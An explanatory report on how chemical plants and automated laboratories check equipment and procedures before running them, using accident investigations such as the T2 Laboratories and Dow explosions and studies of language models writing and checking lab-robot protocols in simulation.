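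The hatch leaked during the first batch, on the night of 3 January 2021. When the crew tightened the lid, it bent in the middle. The next day, workers fitted a gasket half an inch thick in place of the usual eighth of an inch, raised the pressure to 4 psi, saw no leak and restarted the kettle. A gasket four times as thick is hardly a replacement in kind, so the repair was arguably a new change that needed its own PSSR. Two weeks later, maintenance workers opened the hatch to clean a window and replaced the gasket again. The company has no record of a leak test after that job.

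The kettle then made more than 100 batches and passed three monthly inspections. It normally ran close to atmospheric pressure, so these batches were weak evidence about how it would behave at 16 psi. On 8 April, an operator added solvent without realising that the stirrer was off. When the stirrer came on, the solvent hit the hot resin and turned to vapour. The hatch leaked at 9 psi, the vapour exploded and one employee died.

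Federal rules require equipment to match its design specification, which is difficult to confirm by inspection alone when the specification is a pressure. A reviewer could have measured the lid and checked its material without learning whether it would hold. The company could have found out by repeating its 4 psi test at 16 psi, with people at a safe distance.

The investigators found a second discrepancy, which played no part in the leak. The kettle's rupture disc, a thin plate that bursts to release excess pressure, was supposed to burst at no more than 15 psi, but the installed disc was rated at 16.5 psi. Comparing its marking with the company's documents would have revealed this.

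### Dow Plaquemine: lights left in a drum

Dow's plant in Plaquemine, Louisiana, makes ethylene oxide, a flammable and carcinogenic chemical. During a turnaround in May 2023, contractors used portable lights with magnetic bases while cleaning and inspecting the inside of a 16-foot-long drum. Some of the lights were still inside when the drum was closed.

The cleaning and inspection didn't change the design, so they probably didn't trigger a PSSR on their own, though other work in the same turnaround may have. Staff checked the drum using a two-page closure form. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosions, Fires, and Toxic Ethylene Oxide Release at Dow Louisiana Operations*, a coordinator certified that the work was finished, and the next day two operators certified that the drum was free of debris. But the closure process only involved looking in through the manway, usually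 with a flashlight. Much of the interior wasn't visible from there, and a light stuck to the wall could easily have been in the part they couldn't see.

Dow's tool records showed that five lights checked out for the turnaround were never returned. But Dow counted tools for the whole production unit, so nothing connected the missing lights to this drum. Debris found after the accident indicates that at least three had been inside it.

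The unit restarted and ran normally for weeks while the ethylene oxide broke the lights apart. On 14 July, a piece of metal punctured a rupture disc, which let ethylene oxide into a relief pipe. The pipe should have contained nitrogen, which would have prevented a fire, but the nitrogen had leaked away after maintenance in 2020 and air had replaced it. The pipe's pressure sensor had a high-pressure alarm but no low-pressure alarm. The mixture ignited, and the flame reached the drum, which exploded. Nobody was hurt, but the plant released more than 31,000 pounds of ethylene oxide.

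The lights were a setup error. The loss of nitrogen began as a leak, a machine failure, but Dow's plan was also at fault because it included no regular check that the nitrogen was still there. A pre-startup safety review before the June restart could have caught the loss if someone had read the pressure sensor. It often showed slightly less than atmospheric pressure, while Dow's procedure called for 5 psi of nitrogen after maintenance.

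Dow now requires a final inspection from inside any large vessel that holds especially dangerous chemicals. Where a full inspection is impossible, it requires a stricter count of people, tools and materials. In February 2026, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board released its report and asked two standards organisations to cover the closing of vessels in their guidance, which dealt mainly with making vessels safe to enter. Other plants have also left objects inside equipment. In March 2024, fire blankets and insulation left in a heater at ExxonMobil's refinery in Baytown, Texas, led to a fire and the release of 250,000 pounds of hydrogen and naphtha.

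### What the counts can show

Startup is more dangerous than normal running, though estimates of how much more differ. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's Texas City report cites an internal analysis by Amoco, the refinery's previous owner, which found from 15 years of data that incidents were ten times more likely during startups. The digest on startups and shutdowns cites an estimate of five times from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry group, based on a 1992 list of large property losses. It also cites a 2010 study in which half of process safety incidents in refining happened during startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events.

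It isn't clear what the "five times" compares. If it means incidents per hour, and a unit spends 1% of its time starting up, startups would account for only about 5% of incidents. But the U.S. Chemical Safety Board also credits the Center with finding that most incidents happen during startup, which fits better if "five times" compares total incidents.

None of these figures measures how often a PSSR fails. An operator can make a mistake during startup even after an excellent review, and a bad review can lead to an accident much later. A count of startup accidents would leave out the Dow drum, which exploded about seven weeks after staff closed it, the Yenkin-Majestic hatch, which failed after three months, and the Williams reboiler, which burst after twelve years.

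The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's Bayer report lists common process safety management failings in ten of the agency's own investigations. Three involved problems with the pre-startup safety review (PSSR), compared with nine for hazard analysis, eight for management of change and six for operating procedures. These counts don't show how often PSSRs work, because the agency investigates plants where something has gone badly wrong, and some of the other seven may not have been required to hold a PSSR. The three also include Texas City, where nobody held one.

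Counting OSHA's citations under the PSSR paragraph of its rule would also have problems, partly because the agency can cite a single failure in several ways. After the Yenkin-Majestic explosion, it cited the company for failing to record accurate pressure limits, failing to document which engineering codes it had used and failing to investigate the January leak. A good PSSR might have raised the first two before startup, but a count of PSSR citations would not include them. The count also depends on how often inspectors visit. In the Bayer report, the investigators describe comprehensive federal inspections of such plants as infrequent and often prompted by an accident or complaint.

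A successful review leaves no accident to investigate. If an operator finds a closed valve and opens it before startup, the only record may be a line on the plant's repair list. Accident reports can therefore show how reviews fail, but not what share of faults they catch (their recall). They also encourage hindsight bias. The operators who closed the drum with a light inside were closing many vessels during that turnaround and had no particular reason to suspect that one, but once investigators know about the light, it seems obvious that someone should have climbed in to look.

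Plants could learn more from their repair lists, which record the faults that reviews found, by comparing them with faults discovered after startup. Some faults would still go undiscovered. A more direct test would be to introduce a few harmless discrepancies before a walkdown, such as a wrong label on a spare valve, and count how many the team finds.

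## Dry runs and small-scale trials

Reviewers on a walkdown inspect equipment that is standing still, but some faults appear only when something moves, flows or reacts. There are two physical ways to look for these before the real run. In a dry run, people carry out the real procedure on the real equipment without the hazardous or valuable material. In a small-scale trial, they use the real materials in a much smaller quantity, usually in different equipment. (A simulated run in software uses neither.)

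Dry runs and small-scale trials are close to opposites, but both can miss some of the same faults. Suppose operators test an ammonia line that has a brass valve by pumping water through it. The valve opens, shuts and holds pressure, because an afternoon of water doesn't harm brass. A chemist who tests the ammonia in a glass flask won't see a problem either, because the danger comes from contact between the ammonia and the brass. The chemist could add a piece of the valve metal to the flask, but would first need a reason to suspect the valve.

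| Fault | Dry run | Small-scale trial |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan | Shows steps that nobody can carry out as written, such as opening a valve that is out of reach | Shows bad chemistry or biology, if the effect appears in a small quantity |
| Wrong translation | Shows wrong movements, such as a missing tip change | Shows a wrong recipe, if the trial uses the same code |
| Alteration after approval | Shows visible changes that came before the rehearsal, but no later ones | Rarely shows changes to the full-size equipment |
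| Wrong setup | Shows a misplaced rack or a closed valve, but not the wrong liquid in a tube | Shows a bad bottle of reagent, but not a loading error in the later run |
| Machine failure | Shows jams and missed movements, if they happen during the rehearsal | Shows failures only in the machines that the trial uses |

### Running a robot with empty plates

*Performing dry runs*, a help page from the laboratory robot maker Agilent, defines a dry run as running a protocol with empty labware. Agilent tells users to do one for every new protocol and to prepare for it as they would for a real run. It also recommends a dry run as the final check after setting the teachpoints, which are the robot arm's stored positions for each place on the deck. If a teachpoint is slightly off, the gripper may crush or drop a plate, and it is cheaper to discover this with an empty one.

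A dry run could also expose the missing tip change in the PCR example if an observer counts the tips. The robot will use one where the approved protocol needs at least two. Someone watching only for collisions would miss this, because the robot would still run smoothly.

A dry run with an empty plate does not reveal most faults that involve liquid. No bubbles or drips form, and a dirty tip has nothing to carry from one well to the next. The empty DNA and water tubes look the same, and even if an observer could tell them apart, a technician could still swap the real tubes when loading them after the dry run.

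The program may also differ between the dry run and the real one. Programmers often include a dry-run setting that shortens incubations and returns used tips to the rack. Some robots detect the liquid surface and stop with an error at an empty well, so the operator must turn detection off for the dry run. If no one reverses these settings before the real run, the dry run will have introduced a change after approval.

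### Water and other harmless substitutes

Chemical plants often do a water run before startup. Operators fill the vessels with water, start the pumps and stirrers, check the instrument readings against known levels and work through the operating procedure, including the interlocks. A water run is useful for finding plumbing faults. If a crew has left a blind in the ammonia line after maintenance, no water comes out at the other end.

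Stanford Environmental Health & Safety's *Scale Up Safety* advises researchers moving to larger glassware to assemble it empty first, to check that it fits in the fume hood. It then advises them to practise pouring and shaking with water, because large flasks are heavy and hard to control.

Water differs from most process liquids in ways that matter:

- **Viscosity.** A pump that moves water easily may stall on resin. Pipetting robots have the same problem with enzymes, which often come in thick glycerol solutions. At a speed that suits water, the tip may draw up too little.
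- **Density.** Many level instruments work by measuring the pressure at the bottom of a tank. If technicians calibrate one with water, five metres of a solvent with 80% of water's density will read as four.
- **Vapour.** A small leak of water leaves a puddle, while the same leak of a volatile solvent can fill a room with flammable gas.
- **Heat.** Water doesn't react with itself, and most water runs are much cooler than the process.

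A refinery fire in Chalmette, Louisiana, in February 2024 shows the kind of fault a cold test can miss. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Incident Reports* (2026), the refinery ordered a valve with graphite seals, but a supplier delivered one with Teflon seals. The supplier had also attached a tag with the refinery's valve number, which wrongly identified the seals as graphite. The manufacturer's tag gave the correct temperature limit of 232°C. A crew installed the valve on a line carrying oil at 343°C, and six days later it leaked and the oil caught fire. A test with cold water would probably not have revealed the fault, but reading the manufacturer's tag would have.

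Some plants can't use water for a trial run because their materials react with any left after draining. For these plants, a run with only the process solvent, like the one Bayer's staff skipped at Institute, is a closer substitute for real operation.

Radiochemists rehearse with cold runs, which use non-radioactive versions of their materials. Many medical scans use fluorine-18, which loses half its radioactivity in about 110 minutes, so chemists have to work fast. They can practise with ordinary fluorine-19, which has almost the same chemistry. Practice also reduces exposure, since halving the time spent near a source halves the dose. But a reaction that works in a cold run may fail in a real batch, which contains so little fluorine-18 that traces of impurity can interfere. Cold runs generally use far more fluorine.

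In high-containment biology laboratories, trainees practise with water or a harmless microbe before they handle dangerous ones. Practising with water shows whether someone can open a tube while wearing two pairs of gloves, but not whether a droplet landed on a sleeve. To detect stray droplets, trainers can add a fluorescent dye and turn on an ultraviolet lamp, or use a harmless bacterium that grows into visible colonies wherever it lands.

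The same idea would improve the rehearsal of the PCR plate. The researcher could load a harmless piece of DNA that the reaction can copy, instead of running the plate empty, and then complete the PCR. If the DNA-free control gives a signal, something has carried DNA into it. Radiotherapy physicists similarly measure a beam in a phantom, an object that stands in for the patient.

### How much a series of clean runs proves

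Suppose a procedure fails in a fraction p of runs, and each run is independent of the others. The chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 5 clean runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 45%. It falls to 9.5% after 30 clean runs and 1% after 300. For 30 runs or more, 3/n is a good approximation, where n is the number of runs. Five clean runs are weak evidence of reliability, because a robot that spoils one run in ten will still manage five in a row 59% of the time.

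Four successful dry runs are weak evidence that the next run will succeed, even if each tip change is counted separately. At 96 tip changes per run, they give 384 successful changes, which puts the failure rate per change below about 0.8%. But a run succeeds only if all 96 changes work, and at a failure rate of 0.8%, more than half of runs would include at least one failure.

The formula also assumes that someone would notice a failure. If observers notice only half of them, the bound doubles, so 30 apparently clean runs would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 19%. The formula applies only to intermittent faults. The PCR code skips the tip change every time, so an attentive observer will find the fault in one dry run, but even 300 runs may not reveal it if nobody is watching closely.

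A bound on the failure rate from trial runs applies only to later runs that resemble them. Thirty fault-free runs with water, for example, bound the failure rate only for runs with water. If someone edits the code after the twentieth run, the count should start again for any fault the edit could have introduced.

### Tests that caused accidents

A test can put a plant in a dangerous state. On 10 December 2023, a heat exchanger and a reactor exploded at SABIC's plastics plant in Mt. Vernon, Indiana. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board traces the accident partly to a change in how the plant tested the reactor for leaks.

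The plant had been shut for maintenance since September. The reactor's outlet pipe couldn't drain completely, and staff usually left the solidified residue in it because they assumed it was harmless. At 3:16 am, operators began heating the pipe with hot oil. The residue gave off vapour of tetrahydrofuran, a solvent that can react with oxygen to form explosive peroxides. Air entered through an open nozzle on the heat exchanger. Peroxide built up for about 12 hours and then exploded, and the heat ignited the vapour in the reactor. One fragment landed about 150 metres away.

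The startup procedure required operators to add nitrogen to the reactor system while they heated the pipe. They omitted this step because of a new leak test. SABIC used to test the reactor under vacuum during operation, but had switched to testing it with pressurised nitrogen during the maintenance period. The management of change reviewers approved the switch without assessing how the new test would affect other work before startup.

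The new leak test may have been sound by itself, but reviewing it separately from the heating was a mistake because both used the same equipment at about the same time. Practice had also drifted from the heating procedure, which still called for nitrogen. Someone who compared that procedure with the actual nitrogen flow before the hot oil was turned on could have found the problem without knowing anything about peroxides.

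In February 2022, a vacuum ejector, a device for lowering pressure, ruptured at Marathon's refinery in Garyville, Louisiana, because an operator had left a valve open after a preparatory step. Operators had blown nitrogen through a unit to remove air before restarting it, and some of the nitrogen passed through the ejector, which was not in use. Afterwards, an operator closed one of the ejector's valves but left the one on the high-pressure side open. During startup, the pressure in the ejector rose to about 1,465 psi, four times what it was designed to withstand. The fire that followed the rupture caused about $54 million in damage. The startup procedure had no step for isolating the ejector, so the accident could happen even if an operator followed the procedure correctly.

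Substitutes chosen for safety can also be hazardous. In January 2023, two employees at a Northrop Grumman plant in Magna, Utah, spent a day looking for argon leaks in an empty pressure vessel. Argon isn't toxic or flammable, but it displaces air. It leaked into a basement while the ventilation was off. The two men took off their oxygen monitors at the end of the shift, then went back down without them and suffocated.

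A trial with a large quantity of the real material lacks the usual protections of a small batch and a safer substitute. The European Commission's *MAHBulletin* (2016), which reviews accidents involving runaway reactions, describes an accident at a chemical plant in Himeji, Japan, in 2012. To prepare for a test of a distillation column, staff filled a 70-cubic-metre tank with much more acrylic acid than it normally held. Nobody started the system that circulated liquid to the top of the tank, where the acid stayed hot and began reacting with itself. The tank had too few thermometers for staff to detect this. It exploded while firefighters were spraying it, killing one of them and injuring 36 people.

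### Why reactions overheat at scale

A reacting mixture produces heat throughout its volume but loses it through its surface. If a vessel keeps the same shape as it grows, its surface area increases with the square of its length and its volume with the cube, so the cooling area per litre is inversely proportional to length. Going from 0.1 litres to 1,000 litres multiplies the volume by 10,000 and the length by the cube root of that, so the cooling area per litre falls about 21-fold.

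When the temperature is steady, the vessel loses heat as fast as the reaction produces it:

qV = UA(T − T꜀)

Here q is the heat produced per litre per second, V is the volume, U measures how easily heat passes through the wall, A is the cooling area, T is the temperature of the mixture and T꜀ that of the coolant. If a flask is 1°C warmer than its water bath, the larger vessel, with the same q and U, would have to be about 21°C warmer than its coolant. But many reactions roughly double in speed with every 10°C, so this one would now be producing more than four times as much heat. The European Commission's bulletin explains that cooling increases linearly with temperature, while heat production increases exponentially. Beyond a certain point the cooling can't catch up, and the result is called a runaway reaction.

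The worst case is a vessel that loses no heat at all. Salim and Sharratt (2019), in *Chemical Reaction Safety Workshop*, give the formula for how much its contents would warm up, the adiabatic temperature rise:

ΔT = Q / c

Q is the energy the reaction releases per kilogram of mixture, and c is the specific heat, the energy needed to warm a kilogram by one degree. Suppose a reaction at 80°C releases 500 kJ/kg, and the mixture has a specific heat of 2 kJ/kg per degree. Without cooling, the temperature would rise by 250°C, to 330°C. Salim and Sharratt class a rise of this size as "critical", their second most severe category. If the cooling fails when half the material has reacted, the remaining half can add only 125°C, bringing the mixture to 205°C. That may still be hot enough to start a second reaction, such as the solvent breaking down.

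This formula doesn't include the size of the vessel, so a test tube of the mixture could get as hot as a tank of it if the tube kept its heat. But a test tube usually loses heat too quickly for anyone to notice the temperature rise, so a dangerous reaction can look mild in an ordinary small-scale trial.

### T2 Laboratories: 110 test batches

T2 Laboratories in Jacksonville, Florida, made a petrol additive. In the first step, molten sodium reacted with an organic compound in a solvent called diglyme. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009), one owner, a chemist, ran about 110 test batches in a one-litre reactor in 2000 and 2001. He reported no extreme heating. The reactor sometimes needed heat and never needed cooling.

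T2 ran 110 batches in a one-litre reactor without overheating. By the formula for clean runs, this put the rate of overheating below 2.7%, but only for that reactor. T2 then built a plant around a reactor that held 2,450 gallons, or about 9,300 litres. If the two reactors had the same shape, the large one had about one twenty-first as much cooling area per litre.

The first full-size batch, in January 2004, heated up unexpectedly, so T2 added cooling to the first step. Two more of the first ten batches produced unexpected heat, and in one of them the reaction ran away. These batches were in effect a second trial, and they revealed a heating problem that the small ones had not. But T2 changed the recipe for each of the first ten batches, which made the cause hard to isolate. After the eleventh, the other owner told investors that the startup had been successful. In 2005 the company made its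 batches a third larger, with no record of further analysis.

On 19 December 2007, during batch 175, the operator reported a cooling problem. Ten minutes later the reactor burst, and its contents exploded with the force of 1,400 pounds of TNT. Four people died and 32 were injured.

The investigators found that a second, more violent reaction between the sodium and the solvent begins above 199°C, but the chemist's test batches had never gone above 193°C. The cooling was lost through a machine failure, but the plan was also wrong. The cooling system had no backup, and the rupture disc was set to burst at 400 psi. A disc set at 75 psi would probably have released the contents before the second reaction began. A consultant had told T2 that it needed a formal hazard study, but the investigators found no sign that anyone did one.

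### What reaction calorimetry adds

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's investigators tested T2's recipe in a calorimeter, which measures the heat a reaction gives off. Its sealed cell held 116 millilitres, and one of the tests used about 50 grams of material. The apparatus minimised heat loss so that the small sample would behave more like a large tank. The temperature rose by as much as 1,300°C per minute, and the cell burst. This hazard had gone undetected in 110 earlier one-litre batches.

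The result depended on sealing the cell. In earlier tests with open cells, some of the solvent evaporated and carried heat away, so the investigators saw signs of the second reaction but not the full runaway.

Britain's workplace-safety regulator, HSE, describes calorimetric screening tests that use a few milligrams of a material to find the temperature at which it starts to decompose. Adiabatic calorimeters, which keep in as much heat as possible, then show how fast the temperature and pressure would rise after a failure. HSE says calculations and a literature search are useful first steps but no substitute for testing.

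A reaction calorimeter runs the intended process, typically with 300 to 2,000 grams of material, and measures the heat flow throughout. *Scale up heat transfer based on reaction calorimetry* gives the accuracy of these measurements as about 0.1 watts per litre. In a typical organic mixture with perfect insulation, heat at that rate would raise the temperature by only about 4°C a day. Engineers combine the measurements with a model of the reaction's speed to predict how vessels of any size will behave. They can then compare the predicted heat with what the full-size cooling jacket can remove.

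Calorimetry can also show how long operators would have to respond if cooling failed. Salim and Sharratt use the time an uncooled mixture would take to reach its fastest reaction rate. They rate the probability of a runaway as low if this takes more than 24 hours and high if it takes less than eight, because a slow runaway leaves time to restore the cooling.

Small-scale tests apply only to the recipe tested. In 2004, MFG Chemical in Dalton, Georgia, ran three trial batches of a new product in a 30-gallon reactor, then used a different recipe for the first batch in a 4,000-gallon reactor. In earlier bench tests, the company had focused on high yield and low cost and missed a decomposition reaction that needed extra cooling. The full-size batch had a runaway reaction and released toxic gas. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Toxic Chemical Vapor Cloud Release* (2006) reports that the gas forced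 more than 200 families to leave their homes.

### Scaling up in steps, and Texas Tech

Few university chemists have an adiabatic calorimeter, so their safety offices limit the size of each scale-up step instead. Stanford tells researchers never to scale up a reaction more than threefold from the previous run. They may change only the quantities and equipment size, and must test any other change on a small scale first. If anything unexpected happens, they should go back to a smaller batch. Each threefold step reduces the cooling area per litre by about 31%, so a thermometer has a good chance of showing a trend before the reaction becomes uncontrollable. Scaling up from one litre to T2's reactor would have taken nine steps.

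The University of Illinois has the same threefold limit for hazardous reactions but allows larger steps for "mundane" ones. One of its examples of a mundane reaction is the Fischer esterification, a common way to make esters, but Stanford's guide links to an account of a detonation during one. Illinois also recommends a small trial, or "front-run", before using a new batch of a reagent, because purity varies between batches and manufacturers. This is one of the few ways a small-scale trial can catch a wrong setup, provided the full run uses the same bottle.

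A small increase in batch size can still be dangerous if the method also changes. In 2006, managers at Synthron, a chemical company in North Carolina, needed a batch about 12% larger than normal. They put all the extra monomer, the reactive ingredient, into the reactor at the start. This more than doubled the rate at which the mixture released energy. The cooling couldn't keep up, and an explosion killed one worker.

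With explosives, the main safeguard is keeping the amount small. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion* describes a project on materials that might pose a security threat. Two graduate students had been making a nickel compound in batches of 50 to 300 milligrams. They needed more for their tests and worried that separate batches might differ, so they decided to make about 10 grams at once, more than 30 times their largest earlier batch. They didn't consult the professors in charge, and no written rule required them to.

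In their small trials, the compound hadn't exploded on impact when it was wet with water or hexane, so the students assumed a larger amount would behave the same way. On 7 January 2010, the senior student found clumps in the product, put about half of it in a mortar with hexane and gently broke them up with a pestle. He took off his goggles and walked away, then came back and stirred it once more without putting them back on. The compound detonated, and he lost three fingers, burned his hands and face, and injured an eye.

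The professors had set a limit of 100 milligrams, but only verbally. None of the students the investigators interviewed knew of this strict limit, and they thought 200 to 300 milligrams was acceptable. The 10-gram batch therefore exceeded a limit that most of the people doing the work didn't know about. A colleague checking the bench that morning would have had no written limit to compare the batch with.

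A written limit on batch size can also fail if it doesn't account for residue that builds up on the equipment. Texas Tech University's *Failure to Properly Clean Equipment Allows for Buildup of Energetic Materials* describes a second detonation, in January 2018. The procedure limited each batch of aluminium and iodine oxide powder to 10 to 20 milligrams, but a student needed 2 grams, which meant grinding at least a hundred batches. Residue accumulated on the equipment and detonated during grinding, leaving the student with a minor burn on one hand.

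## Simulated runs of laboratory robot protocols

Physical trials use up time and materials, and some injure people. A simulated run avoids this because it happens entirely in software. It takes the robot's code as input, so it can expose errors in translating the protocol minutes after a person or a language model has written the code.

"Simulation" can refer to several checks, and a protocol can pass one and fail another. These checks differ mainly in how much of the laboratory the software represents.

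| Check | What goes in | How it finds a fault | What it misses on the PCR plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax and device capability | The code and a list of each device's commands | A command or setting isn't on the list | The tip setting left at its default, which is valid |
| State of the deck | The code and the position and contents of every plate, tube and tip rack | A running total becomes impossible, such as a negative volume | DNA carried over on a used tip |
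| Rules about the assay | The code and written rules for that type of experiment | A step breaks a rule | Water and DNA tubes swapped by a technician |
| Physical movement | The commands and 3D models of the machines | Objects collide, or one is missing or out of reach | The used tip, because it moves exactly like a fresh one |

### Syntax and device capability

The simplest check compares each command with a description of the equipment. In PRISM, a system that Hsu and colleagues built at Argonne National Laboratory, a control program called MADSci first reads the whole list of robot actions. For each action, it checks that no required field is empty, that the laboratory has the robot, and that the robot can perform the action with the values given. A command for the plate sealer to pipette, for example, would fail this check immediately.

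Manufacturers offer similar tools. Bai and colleagues had an AI agent write a 236-command protocol for making quantum dots (tiny semiconductor crystals). The agent ran it in an Opentrons simulator that matched the robot's software version, which matters because commands can change between versions. It then recorded the file's hash, a string computed from the contents that changes if anyone edits them. The software that screened files before they reached the robot rejected any file with a different hash. Without such a check, someone could simulate one version of a protocol and run another.

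Another approach is to avoid having the language model write the machine's file directly. *AutoLabs* (2025) describes a system from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in which models write the experiment as steps in a simple fixed format. Mostly conventional code then converts the steps into the long file that the liquid handler needs. This prevents many formatting errors, but the code will still convert steps that are wrong.

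None of these checks catches the missing tip change on the PCR plate, because code that leaves the tip setting at its default is valid.

### Volumes, tips and positions on the deck

A deck simulator starts with a list of what is on the deck, applies each command in turn and updates the volumes and the number of tips left. If a command draws 50 microlitres from a well that holds 30, the simulator reports an error.

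*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller et al., 2026) describes VERID, a Google system that requires a simulated run before each block of commands. VERID keeps a continuous record of the deck. It copies this record and runs the commands on the copy, fast-forwarding through any waiting time. It rejects commands that would pipette into a plate with its lid on, run out of tips, draw air from an empty well or make a well overflow. Just before the robot starts, VERID repeats the check against the latest record, because an earlier block may have stopped halfway and left the deck in an unexpected state.

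In one experiment, an AI agent planned to lower eight pipette tips into a trough together. The tips span at least 72.0 mm and the trough is 71.2 mm long, so the simulator rejected the move. The agent then changed its plan to mix with seven tips. A person reading the code would have been unlikely to notice the 0.8 mm difference.

The simulator's liquid records are correct only if the starting entries are correct. If a technician swaps the water and the DNA, the simulator will track the volume of each under the wrong name.

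Opentrons offers a visual version of this check. Demaitre (2026) reports in *Opentrons introduces dynamic simulation, visualization for AI-generated lab workflows* that the company announced it in March for its Flex robot and planned to release it in April. Users can step through a protocol, watch the liquid levels change and open a closer view of any position on the deck, but they have to spot any errors themselves. Someone stepping through the PCR protocol could see the pipette go from the DNA wells to the water without collecting a new tip, if they knew to look for that. Spotting the error would be much harder in a protocol with 10,000 actions, which the company's chief executive, James Atwood, says the preview can handle.

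Atwood also says the preview lets researchers understand exactly how the robot will behave, but in the same interview he acknowledges that many problems become visible only when an experiment is physically run. The announcement includes no figures for how many faults users find with the preview.

### Rules about the assay

Reusing the tip in the PCR example is wrong because the eighth well is a control. The mistake breaks no law of arithmetic or mechanics, so a program can't detect it without some information about what a control is for.

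The pre-run checker in AEGIS, which Setty and colleagues developed at Argonne, uses 22 written rules about assays (laboratory tests). One rule requires a fresh tip between any DNA sample and the no-template control. Others cover the order of dilutions, mixing after each dilution, and which wells should receive a drug. A language model receives the rules, the protocol's Python code and a description of the Opentrons commands, including how the tip setting works. It identifies the type of assay, checks the protocol against the rules, lists the wells affected by any violation, and passes or fails the protocol.

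Setty and colleagues tested the checker on 24 protocols. Eleven were the Opentrons protocols they had expected to be correct, and they planted one bug in each of the other 13. All five language models they tried found all 13 bugs.

The models also flagged two serial dilutions, in which a robot dilutes a liquid repeatedly from one well to the next. These were the two official tutorials with real tip-reuse bugs. Setty and colleagues therefore calculated a second set of scores that counted 15 protocols as faulty and nine as correct. They used F1, a common measure that penalises both missed faults and false alarms:

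F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of faulty protocols that the checker flags, FP is the number of false alarms, and FN is the number of faulty protocols it misses. A perfect checker scores 1. The best models found all 15 faulty protocols and raised one false alarm, which gives 30/31, or 0.97.

| Checker | Faulty protocols found (of 15) | False alarms (of 9) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, Claude Opus 4 or Nemotron-3 Ultra, with rules | 15 | 1 | 0.97 |
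| GPT-4o, with rules | 15 | 2 | 0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with rules | 15 | 3 | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4, without rules | 15 | 3 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o, Nemotron-3 Ultra or Claude Sonnet 4.5, without rules | 15 | 8 | 0.79 |
| Hypothetical checker that rejects everything | 15 | 9 | 0.77 |
| Text patterns only, no language model | 10 | 2 (implied by the F1) | 0.74 |

The pattern checker searched the code for text typical of each violation. It missed five faults, four of which could be found only by following the program's logic. In one kind, a loop reused a tip because the code relied on the default setting, much as happened with the PCR plate.

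The three models with an F1 of 0.79 each rejected 23 of the 24 protocols. A checker that rejected everything would score almost as well, and researchers would soon learn to ignore it. For these models, the rules mainly reduced false alarms. Claude Opus 4 did well even without the rules, which is better evidence that a language model can find faults nobody has listed.

That ability matters because each planted bug broke exactly one of the 22 rules, so Setty and colleagues describe the test as a measure of how well the checker covers its rules and don't claim that the checker detects unfamiliar errors. Elsewhere they write that it never misses a real bug. That claim is too strong because, by the formula for clean runs, catching 15 bugs out of 15 is consistent with a miss rate as high as 18%, even for faults of the same kind.

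The checker also handled several faults at once. Claude Opus 4 found all eight bugs planted across three further protocols. Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle, since the slowest model mentioned, Nemotron-3 Ultra, took about a minute per protocol. The checker reads only code, so AEGIS has a separate camera monitor for physical failures during the run.

### Physical movement in a digital twin

A short instruction such as "seal the plate" can require several machines. An arm has to collect the plate, turn it the right way round and put it in the sealer, and some devices need to open first. PRISM tests these movements in a digital twin.

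Hsu and colleagues built the twin from 3D models of each machine, adding solid surfaces and moving joints. They arranged the virtual machines to match their laboratory, which has a liquid handler, a sealer, a peeler that removes seals, a thermocycler for heating and cooling, and a plate reader that measures fluorescence. A robot arm on a rail carries plates between them.

MADSci controls the real and virtual machines in the same way, and only the interface modules that pass its commands to each machine differ. A simulated run therefore tests MADSci's scheduling and error handling as well as the protocol, but not the real interface modules, because the simulation replaces them.

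The digital twin reports an error if two objects touch when they shouldn't, but ignores intended contact such as a gripper picking up a plate. It also checks whether the plate is in the expected position and whether the arm can reach its target. MADSci stops at the first error and returns a description in English. A language model then revises the protocol and the simulation starts again. The revised protocol needs new approval, because the model may have changed the experiment while fixing the movement.

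In a preprint, Hsu and colleagues gave six language models from 2025 the same English steps for a PCR experiment. The correct sequence has 18 robot actions. Five of the models failed to open the thermocycler and the plate reader before inserting the plate. According to the preprint's action-by-action comparison, four of these five included the commands to open the devices, but put them after the arm had moved the plate. On real equipment, the arm would have pushed the plate into a closed device.

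| Simulated runs until the protocol passed | Models |
|---|---|
| One | GPT-5 |
| Two | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Three | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Three, but with a necessary step missing | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |

Whether a model needed two runs or three depended on how it responded to the first error message. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had made the same mistake with both devices and fixed both after that message. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash fixed only the mistake in the message, so they needed another run to find the other. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite misdiagnosed the first error and introduced new ones before it produced a working sequence.

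Flash-Lite's protocol passed every check in the simulation, but it left out the step of peeling the seal off the plate before the fluorescence reading. The plate reader needs an unsealed plate to give correct results, but in the simulation a sealed plate fits into it without hitting anything. A researcher noticed the omission and told the model, which added the step on its fourth attempt.

A second experiment, Cell Painting, was easier for the models but harder to judge by simulation. It stains different parts of cells so that a microscope can record their shape. All six models wrote a sequence that passed on the first attempt, but they interpreted the instructions differently. They set "room temperature" anywhere from 22°C to 25°C. When the instructions called for storing a sealed plate at 4°C indefinitely, five models left it out of the incubator with a note for the researcher. GPT-5 put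 it in for 24 hours and noted that the researcher could change the time. The twin cannot determine which of these choices suits the experiment.

It also can't find the tip fault on the PCR plate. The whole pipetting program is the first of the 18 actions, and Setty and colleagues note that PRISM's twin doesn't simulate what happens inside the tip. The twin also moves its machines between preset positions and isn't meant to reproduce exact placement, so a slightly wrong arm position could pass in simulation. This is a good reason to do a dry run as well.

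### Language models reviewing their own protocols

Hsu and colleagues tested whether a language model could find these errors by rereading its own text, which would avoid the considerable work of building a twin. They turned the simulation off and gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a plan that would put two plates in the plate reader, which holds only one.

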